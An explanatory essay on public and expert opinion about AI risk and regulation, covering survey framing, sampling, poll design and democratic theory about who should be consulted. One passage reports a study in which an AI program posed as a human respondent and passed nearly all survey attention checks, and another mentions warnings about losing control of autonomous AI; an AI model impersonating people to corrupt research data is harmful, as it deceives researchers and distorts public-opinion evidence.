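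An earlier version of the study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics, most of whom worked in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios from a list of 71, such as AI creating many jobs or AI regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%.

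The experts saw less risk than the public (19% against 35%) and more benefit (15% against −5%). Both groups viewed the average scenario negatively overall, but the experts less so (−4% against −20%). The public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the experts did. The experts were more confident that AI would improve people's health and that it would favour certain groups.

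Brauner and colleagues then calculated how strongly each person's ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall judgement. Benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk among the experts, but only about twice as much among the public. This suggests that the two groups differ in their values as well as their expectations, because the public gives the same risk more weight relative to benefit.

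However, the difference in weights explains almost none of the average gap. The study's equation for experts has a lower starting point, which offsets the smaller weight they give to risk. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into that equation produces an overall score of about −20%, the same as the public's actual score. On these figures, the public judged AI more harshly because it considered AI riskier and less useful. That disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values, because calling something "useful" involves a judgement about what is worth having.

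The expert sample was also small and informally recruited. The researchers invited about 450 people by email, starting with their own contacts, and asked them to pass the invitation on. They kept answers from 119 people, fewer than half of whom described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. The rest said they were well informed or had basic knowledge. The study is better evidence about academics who work with AI than about the people who build frontier models.

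Research on other technologies suggests more clearly that values shape judgments of risk. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology, which found that differences in knowledge could not fully explain their disagreement about risk. Research from the 1990s on nuclear waste found that attitudes and moral values influenced perceived risk more than cognitive factors did.

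### An experiment in seven countries

People answering ordinary polls can easily favour every goal because they don't have to say what they would give up. In AP-NORC's poll, for example, most respondents thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, protect workers, limit environmental harm and grow the economy, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. A conjoint experiment shows people pairs of invented options whose features vary at random, then asks which option they prefer. In this case the options were proposals for regulating AI, and each had three features:

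- its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation in AI
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
- it would apply either nationally or internationally.

Someone might have to choose between a national safety rule written by government officials and an international rule to promote innovation written by technology firms. That choice alone doesn't show which feature mattered. But each person judged nine pairs, for more than 128,000 choices in all, and a computer mixed the features so that safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from a government or apply internationally. If people still chose safety proposals more often, safety must have been the reason.

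People chose a proposal about 56% of the time if it was for safety and 44% if it was for innovation, a difference of 12 percentage points. This understates their preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%.

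The other preferences were about a quarter as strong. People slightly favoured governments over technology firms and international rules over national ones. Each set of questions was about AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and followed a short introduction that gave both benefits and risks. People preferred safety by a similar amount in all three areas, but in the workplace they had no clear preference between governments and firms.

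The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. The Chinese result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), meaning that a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if people had no preference. Lundgren and Tallberg report that the Indian result also fell just short of significance, but that both results were significant without the survey weights. The weights had a large effect in India, where the panel included so few less-educated people that some respondents counted up to 17 times as much as the average respondent.

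People who only weakly prefer safety over innovation can still support regulation. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of regulating AI, at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, while Indians were the least supportive at 4.8, still above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries may care more about economic growth, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

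International rules have the least public support in the two countries that lead in AI. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 and found a similar split in the United States, with 51% in favour of coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% in favour of acting independently.

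The researchers also compared "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. Elite respondents preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did, but they preferred governments to technology firms more strongly. The comparison was exploratory, not planned in advance, and the definition of elite did not require expertise in AI. Still, the result resembles Pew's finding that people who expect to benefit from AI are less worried about it.

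Support for regulation was higher among educated and well-paid people, and among those who answered three factual questions about AI correctly, so it would be wrong to infer that people become less cautious as they learn more. Experts may be optimistic more because they chose a career in AI, or benefit from it, than because they know how it works.

The sample came from opt-in panels, and about four in ten people failed a rather demanding attention check. Excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger. A bigger limitation is that the proposals didn't state what people would have to give up. Some people who chose safety over innovation in the abstract might choose differently if the safer option meant waiting five more years for a cancer drug. The experiment also wasn't specifically about frontier AI, so it is better evidence of the priorities people bring to AI than of whether they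 would accept a particular model.

### Experts who want to slow down

Some of the people closest to frontier AI are among the most worried, although experts appear fairly relaxed in Pew's sample. By autumn 2026, warnings about rogue AI agents had started an American debate about safety and economic advantage. Fortune reported that the leaders of companies building frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage.

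Some prominent academics had already warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The warning appeared in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI, wrote it with more than twenty other researchers.

These warnings don't necessarily contradict the Pew survey, because Pew asked about AI's likely effect and the warnings are about the worst possible one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will make Americans healthier and richer, and a 10% chance that it will kill them. She could truthfully tell Pew that she expects a positive effect, and then sign a letter calling for development to stop.

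It is also not obvious which experts are relevant. Someone who builds image-recognition software may know little about biological weapons, and someone who trains frontier models may know little about labour markets. Employees of frontier companies have seen systems that outsiders haven't, which is a good reason to take their warnings seriously. But they are a small and unusual group, and people who think AI is the most important technology in history are more likely to apply for those jobs.

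Company leaders have a financial interest in AI, which makes their warnings more surprising and perhaps more credible. But a slowdown could also suit a company that is already ahead. Most Americans appear to agree with these leaders about the pace of development, but in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

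### Knowing the odds and deciding whether to take them

Experts may be better than other people at estimating what AI will do without being better at deciding how much risk is worth taking. Suppose every engineer at a company agreed that a new model had a one in a thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic, and a good chance of speeding up cancer research. Their knowledge would be a reason to believe both estimates. But whether to release the model would still depend on how to weigh deaths in a pandemic against lives saved by new drugs, and on whether it is fair to endanger people who never agreed to it, and engineers have no special training in either question.

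The distinction between factual and value expertise suggests that experts should estimate the risks and the public or its representatives should decide which ones to accept. That seems a sensible starting point unless one favours rule by the knowledgeable. It also fits how people treat other professionals. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 5% chance of killing him, but the patient decides whether being able to walk again is worth that risk.

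Experts also have a different stake in the decision. In Pew's surveys, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 43% of the public expected AI to harm them. People who expect to gain from a risky decision are poorly placed to make it for those who expect to lose. This stake is also a reason to check experts' forecasts, though it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

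Leaving forecasts to experts and value judgements to the public is harder in practice, partly because people's attitudes to a risk depend on how big they think it is. A government that simply adopted the results of a poll would therefore be letting the public make the forecast as well as the value judgement. If the public wanted AI slowed because it overestimated the danger, the government would be acting on a mistake rather than respecting the public's values. The German figures suggest that this is a serious possibility, since the public's more negative view came from seeing more risk and less benefit.

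But that argument works only if the experts' forecasts are better, and there is less reason to think they are for frontier AI than for surgery. Surgeons have records of thousands of similar operations, but there is no comparable record of how often societies survive building machines more capable than themselves. Experts still know a great deal about what current models can do and how they fail, which helps them judge next year's risks, but their views on the next twenty years deserve less deference.

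Disagreement among experts is another difficulty, and with frontier AI the worried experts include some of the best informed. If one in five engineers thought a new bridge would collapse, no sensible official would open it just because the other four disagreed. The official would want to know why they disagreed, and would be more cautious because a mistake could kill people. How much attention to pay to a worried minority therefore depends partly on how bad it would be if they were right, which is a value judgement made before the facts are settled.

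At present, AI companies' own experts estimate what a model could do, and the companies decide how much danger is too much, often in policies that don't define that limit. Experts can object to this arrangement too. Most of the university experts in Pew's sample lacked confidence in the companies, and most experts in the whole sample feared that the government would regulate too little.

Public opinion would push policy in different directions on police facial recognition and AI development. In the Home Office survey, 64% of adults in England and Wales supported police facial recognition, while 64% of Americans say that AI is developing too fast. These figures come from different countries, but in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Britain was among the places where people most strongly preferred safety to innovation. A British minister who cited public support to justify more facial recognition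 vans would have trouble explaining why the same public's caution about AI should count for less.

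## How much do wording and sampling change what a survey finds?

Surveys measured all the gaps between the public, campaigners and experts, and pollsters can get very different results by changing the question, the answer options or the people who respond. In the Home Office survey, acceptance of live facial recognition can be 24% or 88%, depending on how the answers are added up. In American surveys on frontier AI, these choices have little effect on whether most people want some oversight, but they greatly affect which kind people seem to want.

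### How a question shapes its answer

A framing effect occurs when the way an issue is presented changes how people respond to it. Dietram Scheufele, a communication scholar who has studied framing for almost three decades, describes it in the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026) as "not what information we present, but how we present it".

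The classic demonstration is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group read that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, while under the second there was a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble. Researchers call this equivalence framing because the two descriptions mean the same thing. The effect also appears in polls about bans. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 75% of Americans would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them.

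Emphasis framing brings one consideration to mind rather than another. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) reported that 85% of people would let a hate group hold a rally if the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, and 45% if it began with the risk of violence. By Scheufele's definition, this hardly counts as framing, because the information changes along with the wording. Being swayed by it is also less irrational, since both considerations are relevant. Sniderman and Theriault found that people who heard both arguments tended to return to the side that fitted their own values.

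In a national online experiment, Brewer and Wilson found that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing film robots, had no effect by themselves. Experimenters in the United States and Germany have also changed people's views of AI with news-style articles about its benefits or risks.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were, but about 57% of a comparable group agreed with the reverse. Unless the two groups happened to differ, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

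Schuman and Presser also showed how much survey results depend on the answers a pollster offers. They asked what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. About 62% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only about 5% gave that answer when there was no list.

Some people may have no opinion on an issue until they are asked about it. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), studied Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electricity and housing to private business. Their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been the worse predictor. Converse concluded that a minority had stable opinions and the rest were answering more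 or less at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people with real opinions.

George Bishop and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980). They asked residents of Cincinnati whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. When the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion, fewer than one in ten gave one. The *Washington Post* asked a national sample the same question in 1995, and 43% gave an opinion.

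Polls on AI policy are likely to collect pseudo-opinions. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a poll for the think tank Rethink Priorities, warned about them because the topic was complicated and probably new to most people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, with three possible answers. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, compared with the third expected from random guessing. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), Americans who were given a short text about AI and the environment rated themselves as slightly less informed about the subject than those who had read nothing, perhaps because the text showed them how little they knew.

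Answers from people who know little about an issue can still be informative, because they often draw on attitudes those people already hold. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 American survey in which people who trusted the government were more likely to favour slowing or banning advanced AI, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Someone who has never thought about a licensing scheme for frontier models may still have a firm view of the companies it would cover. Their answer about the scheme is then good evidence of whom they trust, but it doesn't reliably show that they want the scheme.

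### A ban that wins and loses

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in panels, shows how far the alternatives can change a result. The institute campaigns on AI policy and describes itself in *New Polling* (2026) as a research firm that "educates policymakers and the public".

The survey offered respondents three approaches to AI regulation, two at a time. Under "no regulation", users would be responsible for any illegal activity and developers would face no additional rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models. Under a ban, building anything more powerful than existing systems would be illegal until research proved it safe. The survey presented options for new data centres in the respondent's own community in the same way.

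| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or mandatory standards | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Data centres without AI rules or no data centres | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| Data centres without AI rules or with AI safeguards | 6% | 73% | 20% |
| No data centres or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |

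In an AI Policy Institute poll, voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner for a ban could truthfully cite the first result, and an opponent could truthfully cite the second. Voters weren't necessarily confused. *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that all 1,007 people answered all three questions about regulation. Since 66% and 63% add up to 129%, at least 29% of them must have been in both majorities. These people ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, which is a consistent set of preferences.

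At most 21% of respondents preferred a ban to both standards and no regulation, so at least two thirds of the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation did not prefer it to standards. The 63% is better evidence of opposition to leaving AI unregulated than of support for a ban, which is also how the institute interprets it.

The same calculation is much less informative for data centres. Support for keeping them out fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards, but we can be certain only that at least 4% of people ranked regulated data centres first, none second and unregulated ones last (57 + 47 − 100). The true figure is probably higher. The regulated option combined safety requirements with transparency rules and help for workers who lose their jobs, so it is also hard to tell which safeguard changed people's minds. None of these safeguards addressed noise or electricity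 bills, which may be why 38% still wanted no data centre.

The AI Policy Institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but the full questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026) do not support this claim for the three main pairings. The description of standards mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but not slower innovation, higher prices or competition from China, so voters would have had to think of those objections themselves. Other questions in the survey did give both sides, and support was still high. After reading that government testing of AI models might slow American development and give officials too much influence over companies, 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it.

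The institute also says that it used split-sample experiments, in which different people receive different wordings, and that support for oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight "framings". But nearly everyone answered all eight questions, and the questions described different policies, such as voluntary or compulsory review and standards led by companies or by the government. The range therefore shows that several kinds of oversight are popular, but not how much wording alone would change support for any one of them.

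The survey's highest figures come from statements that people could agree or disagree with. For example, 82% agreed that AI companies should show they can control smarter-than-human systems before building any. This resembles the ban, which only 21% preferred to standards, so at least 61% of people must have agreed with the statement without choosing the ban. The two proposals do differ, since a system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But the statement also had no competing option, and the institute didn't ask anyone about the opposite statement, so we can't tell how many of the 82% would have agreed with that too.

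It is possible to make all these criticisms only because the institute published every question and every result. Many sponsors don't.

### Majorities for oversight are hard to move

Randomised experiments are the best way to measure the effect of wording, because each respondent sees a version chosen at random. An early one concerned an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on some AI development. In an initial poll, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked about the pause. 69% supported it and 13% opposed it. Critics pointed out that the question didn't mention anyone who opposed a pause.

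YouGov then split a new sample into three groups. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the one-sided sentence about the letter, and 60% with arguments for and against. The sentence about the letter had added about three percentage points. But support had been 69% in the first poll, which used the same sentence, so the sample, the date or something else about the survey apparently made more difference than the wording people had complained about.

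Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults in the same month, telling them that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and that others disagreed. It found 51% in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more balanced wording explains the lower support. The neutral option probably also drew people away from both sides, but it can't account for the whole gap. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause in this poll, compared with 74% of those who read both arguments in YouGov's.

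Today's AI systems are far more capable than the ones people had in mind when they answered those polls. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a similar result from summer 2025, when 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. The question began with "some experts have proposed", again without mentioning experts who disagreed. Judging by YouGov's experiment, a balanced version might have reduced support a little, but probably not below half.

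Longer messages have more effect, but still not enough to reverse a majority. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned each person to read either nothing or one of three invented political speeches about automation and AI. The optimistic speech promised new jobs and support for innovation, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

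Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic speech reduced this by 2.6 percentage points, while the balanced speech raised it by 4.0 and the pessimistic one by 6.7. Support therefore ranged from about 61% to 71%, depending on which politician's speech people had read. That difference would be large in an election, but a majority supported intervention in every group.

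Brodeur and colleagues found the same pattern with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could save energy and speed up the move away from fossil fuels, others read that it used as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read neither. People then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42. The negative message raised support by about 5 points, and the positive one lowered it by about 4, though that drop could have been chance. On average, all three groups clearly favoured stricter regulation. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

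The experiments have mostly tested a single message that people read once. A well-funded campaign lasting months might change opinions more, and opponents would presumably respond to it.

### Beliefs, priorities and remedies move more easily

The environmental messages had much larger effects on what people believed. On another scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's likely effect on the environment at about 9 on average. The positive message raised this by about 21 points, and the negative one lowered it by about 29. People can evidently change their minds about AI's environmental effects without changing their views on regulation much, perhaps because they have other reasons to want regulation.

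Support for a particular policy also changed more than support for regulation in general. The positive message raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by about 15 points, but it described how AI saves energy in buildings, so it was close to an argument for those subsidies.

The pessimistic speech in the three-country experiment also changed the reasons people gave for their views. It made them 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their views on intervention, nearly twice its effect on the views themselves. A government that wants to know why people support regulation should therefore be careful about asking just after a week of headlines about redundancies.

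The facts in a message appear to matter more than its vocabulary. Critics of AI companies often worry that describing software in human terms, as if it thinks or decides, misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave Americans articles about chatbots or recommendation systems in two versions. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording had little or no effect on views about losing control of AI, AI replacing workers or AI's overall impact on society.

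Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society than they had before and had less confidence in safety testing. The study had no group that read nothing, and people answered before and after in the same sitting, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. But the result suggests that the human-like wording failed to change opinions because it was weak, not because participants were inattentive.

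How much people care about AI is especially easy to exaggerate. In YouGov's 2023 polling, 44% of Americans thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, but the question set no time limit. When Elsey and Moss asked about the next 50 years, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely, and 9% thought so for the next ten years. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war, and 72% said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in daily life. More people worry about AI now, as the autumn 2026 polls show, but people can still call something a grave danger when a pollster brings it up and rarely think about it otherwise.

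Asking people to act is a stricter test than asking for their opinions. Battiston and colleagues offered people a chance to sign a real petition about AI on Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign, but only around 3% did. The researchers point out that 3% of the American population would still be millions of signatures, but people who have just finished a survey about AI are much easier to recruit than everyone else. Hearing a politician talk about AI didn't make people more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced speeches made them about three percentage points less willing.

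### Who answers

A poll's margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. If a pollster selects n people at random and a proportion p of them gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 1,007 people split evenly, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2, presumably because weighting makes some people's answers count more than others', which increases random error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports this loss of precision as a "design effect" of 1.68, which means its survey of 1,330 adults was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

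The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for people who never received an invitation or ignored it, or for badly worded questions. Fox News warns readers of its polls that question wording and order can also affect the results. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban fell by 42 points when the question offered a different alternative, ten times the stated margin of error.

The margin-of-error formula also assumes random selection. Nobody knows what chance each person had of ending up in an opt-in panel, so its margin of error relies on the assumption that the weighting has worked. AP-NORC (2026) recruits at random and the AI Policy Institute doesn't, but both weight their samples by age, gender, race, education and 2024 vote, and AP-NORC also weights by region. If people who take online surveys for money are more used to AI than others of the same age and education, weighting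 by these characteristics won't correct for that difference.

In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of the Pew Research Center measured how much the sampling method affects accuracy by comparing survey answers with reliable figures from government and other sources. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The opt-in samples were least accurate for young and Hispanic adults, some of whom seemed to be clicking through without reading.

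An error of six points would not threaten a majority of 78% to 8%, but it could easily matter where the split was 47% to 38%, as it was between regulated data centres and none. It also makes results for small groups doubtful. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 32% of people aged 18 to 34 opposed a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over. Young voters may be that much more relaxed, but careless answers could explain part of the gap, even though the institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The institute also says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the comparison could not reveal errors that such panels share.

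Some respondents to online surveys may be AI programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reported that an AI program could pose as a person taking surveys and pass 99.8% of standard attention checks. The study did not establish how often people use AI this way.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing one survey is much easier than remaining in a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

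Prolific also paid for the best available estimate of how common the problem is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, compared with about 16% of responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas the chatbots that the researchers tested did better than people, so the flagged answers more likely came from old-fashioned scripts than from chatbots.

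Westwood complained that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool. The tool made no mistakes on 124 surveys completed by people, but with so few tests, it could still wrongly flag up to about 2.4% of human responses. That is more than the share it flagged at the 12 companies, so there may have been no programs answering those surveys. The tool might also miss a program built to evade it. AI agents have improved quickly, and the study's lead author told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

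Fake respondents could hardly affect a national result if they made up 1% of the sample, but at 16% they could make an even split among real people look like 58% to 42% if they all gave the same answer. Probability panels have some protection because a program cannot simply sign up, although a real member could still let a chatbot fill in the form. For now, dishonest humans are probably the bigger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes networks of people, often outside the country being surveyed, who swap tips on getting into surveys for the money.

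Many of these errors matter less when a pollster repeats the same question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated its core questions from February and March with another 1,320 adults in June and July. If a question's wording inflates support for regulation, it probably does so by a similar amount both times, so the change between the two surveys is more trustworthy than either percentage.

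### A test for headline polls

A reader can check most headline polls in a few minutes if the pollster has published the full questions. If the pollster hasn't, the headline deserves little weight.

1. **What else could people have chosen?** Look for a missing option that many of them might have liked better, such as safety standards in a choice between a ban and no rules.
2. **Did the question mention a cost?** Almost everyone wants an off switch for dangerous AI when it appears to be free.
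3. **Would the opposite statement also have got a majority?** Agreement with a single statement is weaker evidence than a choice between two.
4. **Could people say that they didn't know?** If hardly anyone did on an obscure subject, many of the opinions are probably new.
5. **How did people get into the sample?** Random selection is better than signing up, and results for small groups in an opt-in panel need particular caution.
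6. **Did a pollster with a different sponsor and different wording find the same thing?** If so, the majority is probably real, even if the exact percentage isn't.

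## Who has a claim to be asked?

A pollster has to choose which population to ask, and that choice can decide the result. The Metropolitan Police planned to put facial recognition cameras on lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Many of the people who walk through those streets live elsewhere in London or abroad. Polls of local residents, all Londoners and everyone who passed the cameras could easily give different results, and a minister could describe any of them as public opinion.

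A vote can't settle who should be asked, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Their proposed solutions differ in whom they include and in how much say they give each person, which can range from a right to be heard, to a vote, to the much greater power of a veto.

### Citizens, and everyone subject to the rules

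The conventional answer is that a state should ask its own citizens. The state acts in their name, spends their taxes and makes the laws they live under, and they can vote its leaders out. On this view, a people can't govern itself if outsiders share in its decisions. British voters would then decide about British police cameras, and American voters about models that American companies release.

Citizenship, however, is a poor guide to whom a decision will affect. A Polish builder who has lived in Croydon for years may pass the cameras every morning but cannot vote in a general election, while a British pensioner in Spain can vote but may never see a camera. In response to this kind of worry, the political theorist Sarah Song argued in 2012 that democracy needs a stable membership, with members who trust one another enough to accept losing a vote and who can hold the same officials to account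 over many decisions. A new electorate for each question would have neither advantage. Her argument is a good reason to let states make decisions, but it is hardly a reason for them to listen only to their citizens.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, would give a say to everyone subject to a state's coercion. His argument, often called the all-subjected principle, runs roughly as follows:

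1. People should be able to direct their own lives and not live under someone else's will.
2. Coercion always puts one person under another's will, even if it leaves that person with plenty of good options. A slave with a generous master is still a slave.
3. A state must therefore either stop coercing people or justify the coercion to them.
4. In a democracy, it isn't enough that people could accept the justification. They must have a real opportunity to take part in the decision as free equals, since otherwise an enlightened dictator's laws would pass the test.

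Abizadeh concluded that foreigners should have a say in a state's border policy, because the state threatens them with force if they try to cross without permission.

*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, a reply to Abizadeh, objects that a state owes democratic legitimation only to people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. On this view, a tourist in Soho would not qualify, because they chose to come and will soon go home. Wellman, in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, also questions whether coercion must be democratically controlled by everyone it reaches. Abizadeh could answer that coercion is not justified just because a visit is short. He also left open what form participation should take, so the tourist might be entitled to a clear sign and a way to complain rather than a vote.

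The all-subjected principle gives people abroad very little say over frontier AI. American law coerces American developers, but a company that releases a model doesn't coerce a farmer in Kenya, even if someone later uses the model to start a pandemic that kills him. Any claim the farmer has to be asked must come from how the release could affect him.

### Everyone whose interests are affected

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can't control.

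The philosopher Robert Goodin developed this intuition in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He thought territory and nationality were only rough guides to whose interests are linked, so he looked for a more exact test. The test can't be who the decision actually affects, because that depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are.

Suppose Congress were deciding whether to make AI companies pay for hospitals in Africa. Passing the proposal would affect millions of Africans, and they shouldn't lose their claim to a vote just because Congress rejects it and their lives go on as before. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Voters can also put new questions on the agenda, so he included everyone whom any decision on any possible agenda might affect. That amounts to giving almost everyone in the world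 a vote on almost everything.

Goodin accepted this result in principle, but it makes the all-affected principle much less useful for deciding whom to ask about a particular camera. A woman in Peru would have the same vote on Croydon's cameras as someone who walks past them every day. Angell and Huseby discuss two remedies in *The All Affected Principle*. One is to weight people's votes in proportion to their stakes. The other, proposed by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, is to give everyone the same total voting power to divide between decisions as they like. The first would require someone to measure every person's stake, and people would dispute the measurements. The second would let people judge their own stakes, and the woman in Peru would probably save her votes for something other than Croydon's cameras.

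She might well spend some of them on frontier AI, where including nearly everyone is less absurd. If an American company's model helped someone make a biological weapon, the disease would spread to other countries. Americans would share the danger but get more of the company's jobs and tax payments, so they might reasonably accept a risk that people elsewhere would refuse. Fung and Gray describe people in the position of those outside America, whose interests are profoundly affected by a decision they have no democratic way to influence. American voters can't just guess what these people want, because the preference for safety over innovation varies between countries. A global citizens' assembly could at least give some of them a hearing.

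Nobody can ask future people. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that this doesn't breach the all-affected principle, because we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. That sounds plainly false, but the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is a respectable argument for something like it. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people will have been born. Those people can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

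Many philosophers, including Parfit, have thought that a choice can be wrong even if it makes no particular person worse off. Leaving a ruined planet to people in the twenty-third century seems to be such a choice. The argument also matters less for AI than it may seem, because many of the people with the most future to lose are already alive. A child born this year could live into the next century but has no vote on frontier models or cameras.

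### Those who bear most of the risk, and those who use the product

If two people will lose their homes to a new road and eight will save a minute on their journey, giving all ten an equal vote seems unfair. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On this view, governments should pay most attention to those who bear most of the risk.

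It is hard to say who has a claim to be asked about facial recognition. People who live near the cameras are scanned most often, but the scans usually have little effect on their lives. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras in the Croydon pilot, SC Media reported, or about 2,700 for every arrest.

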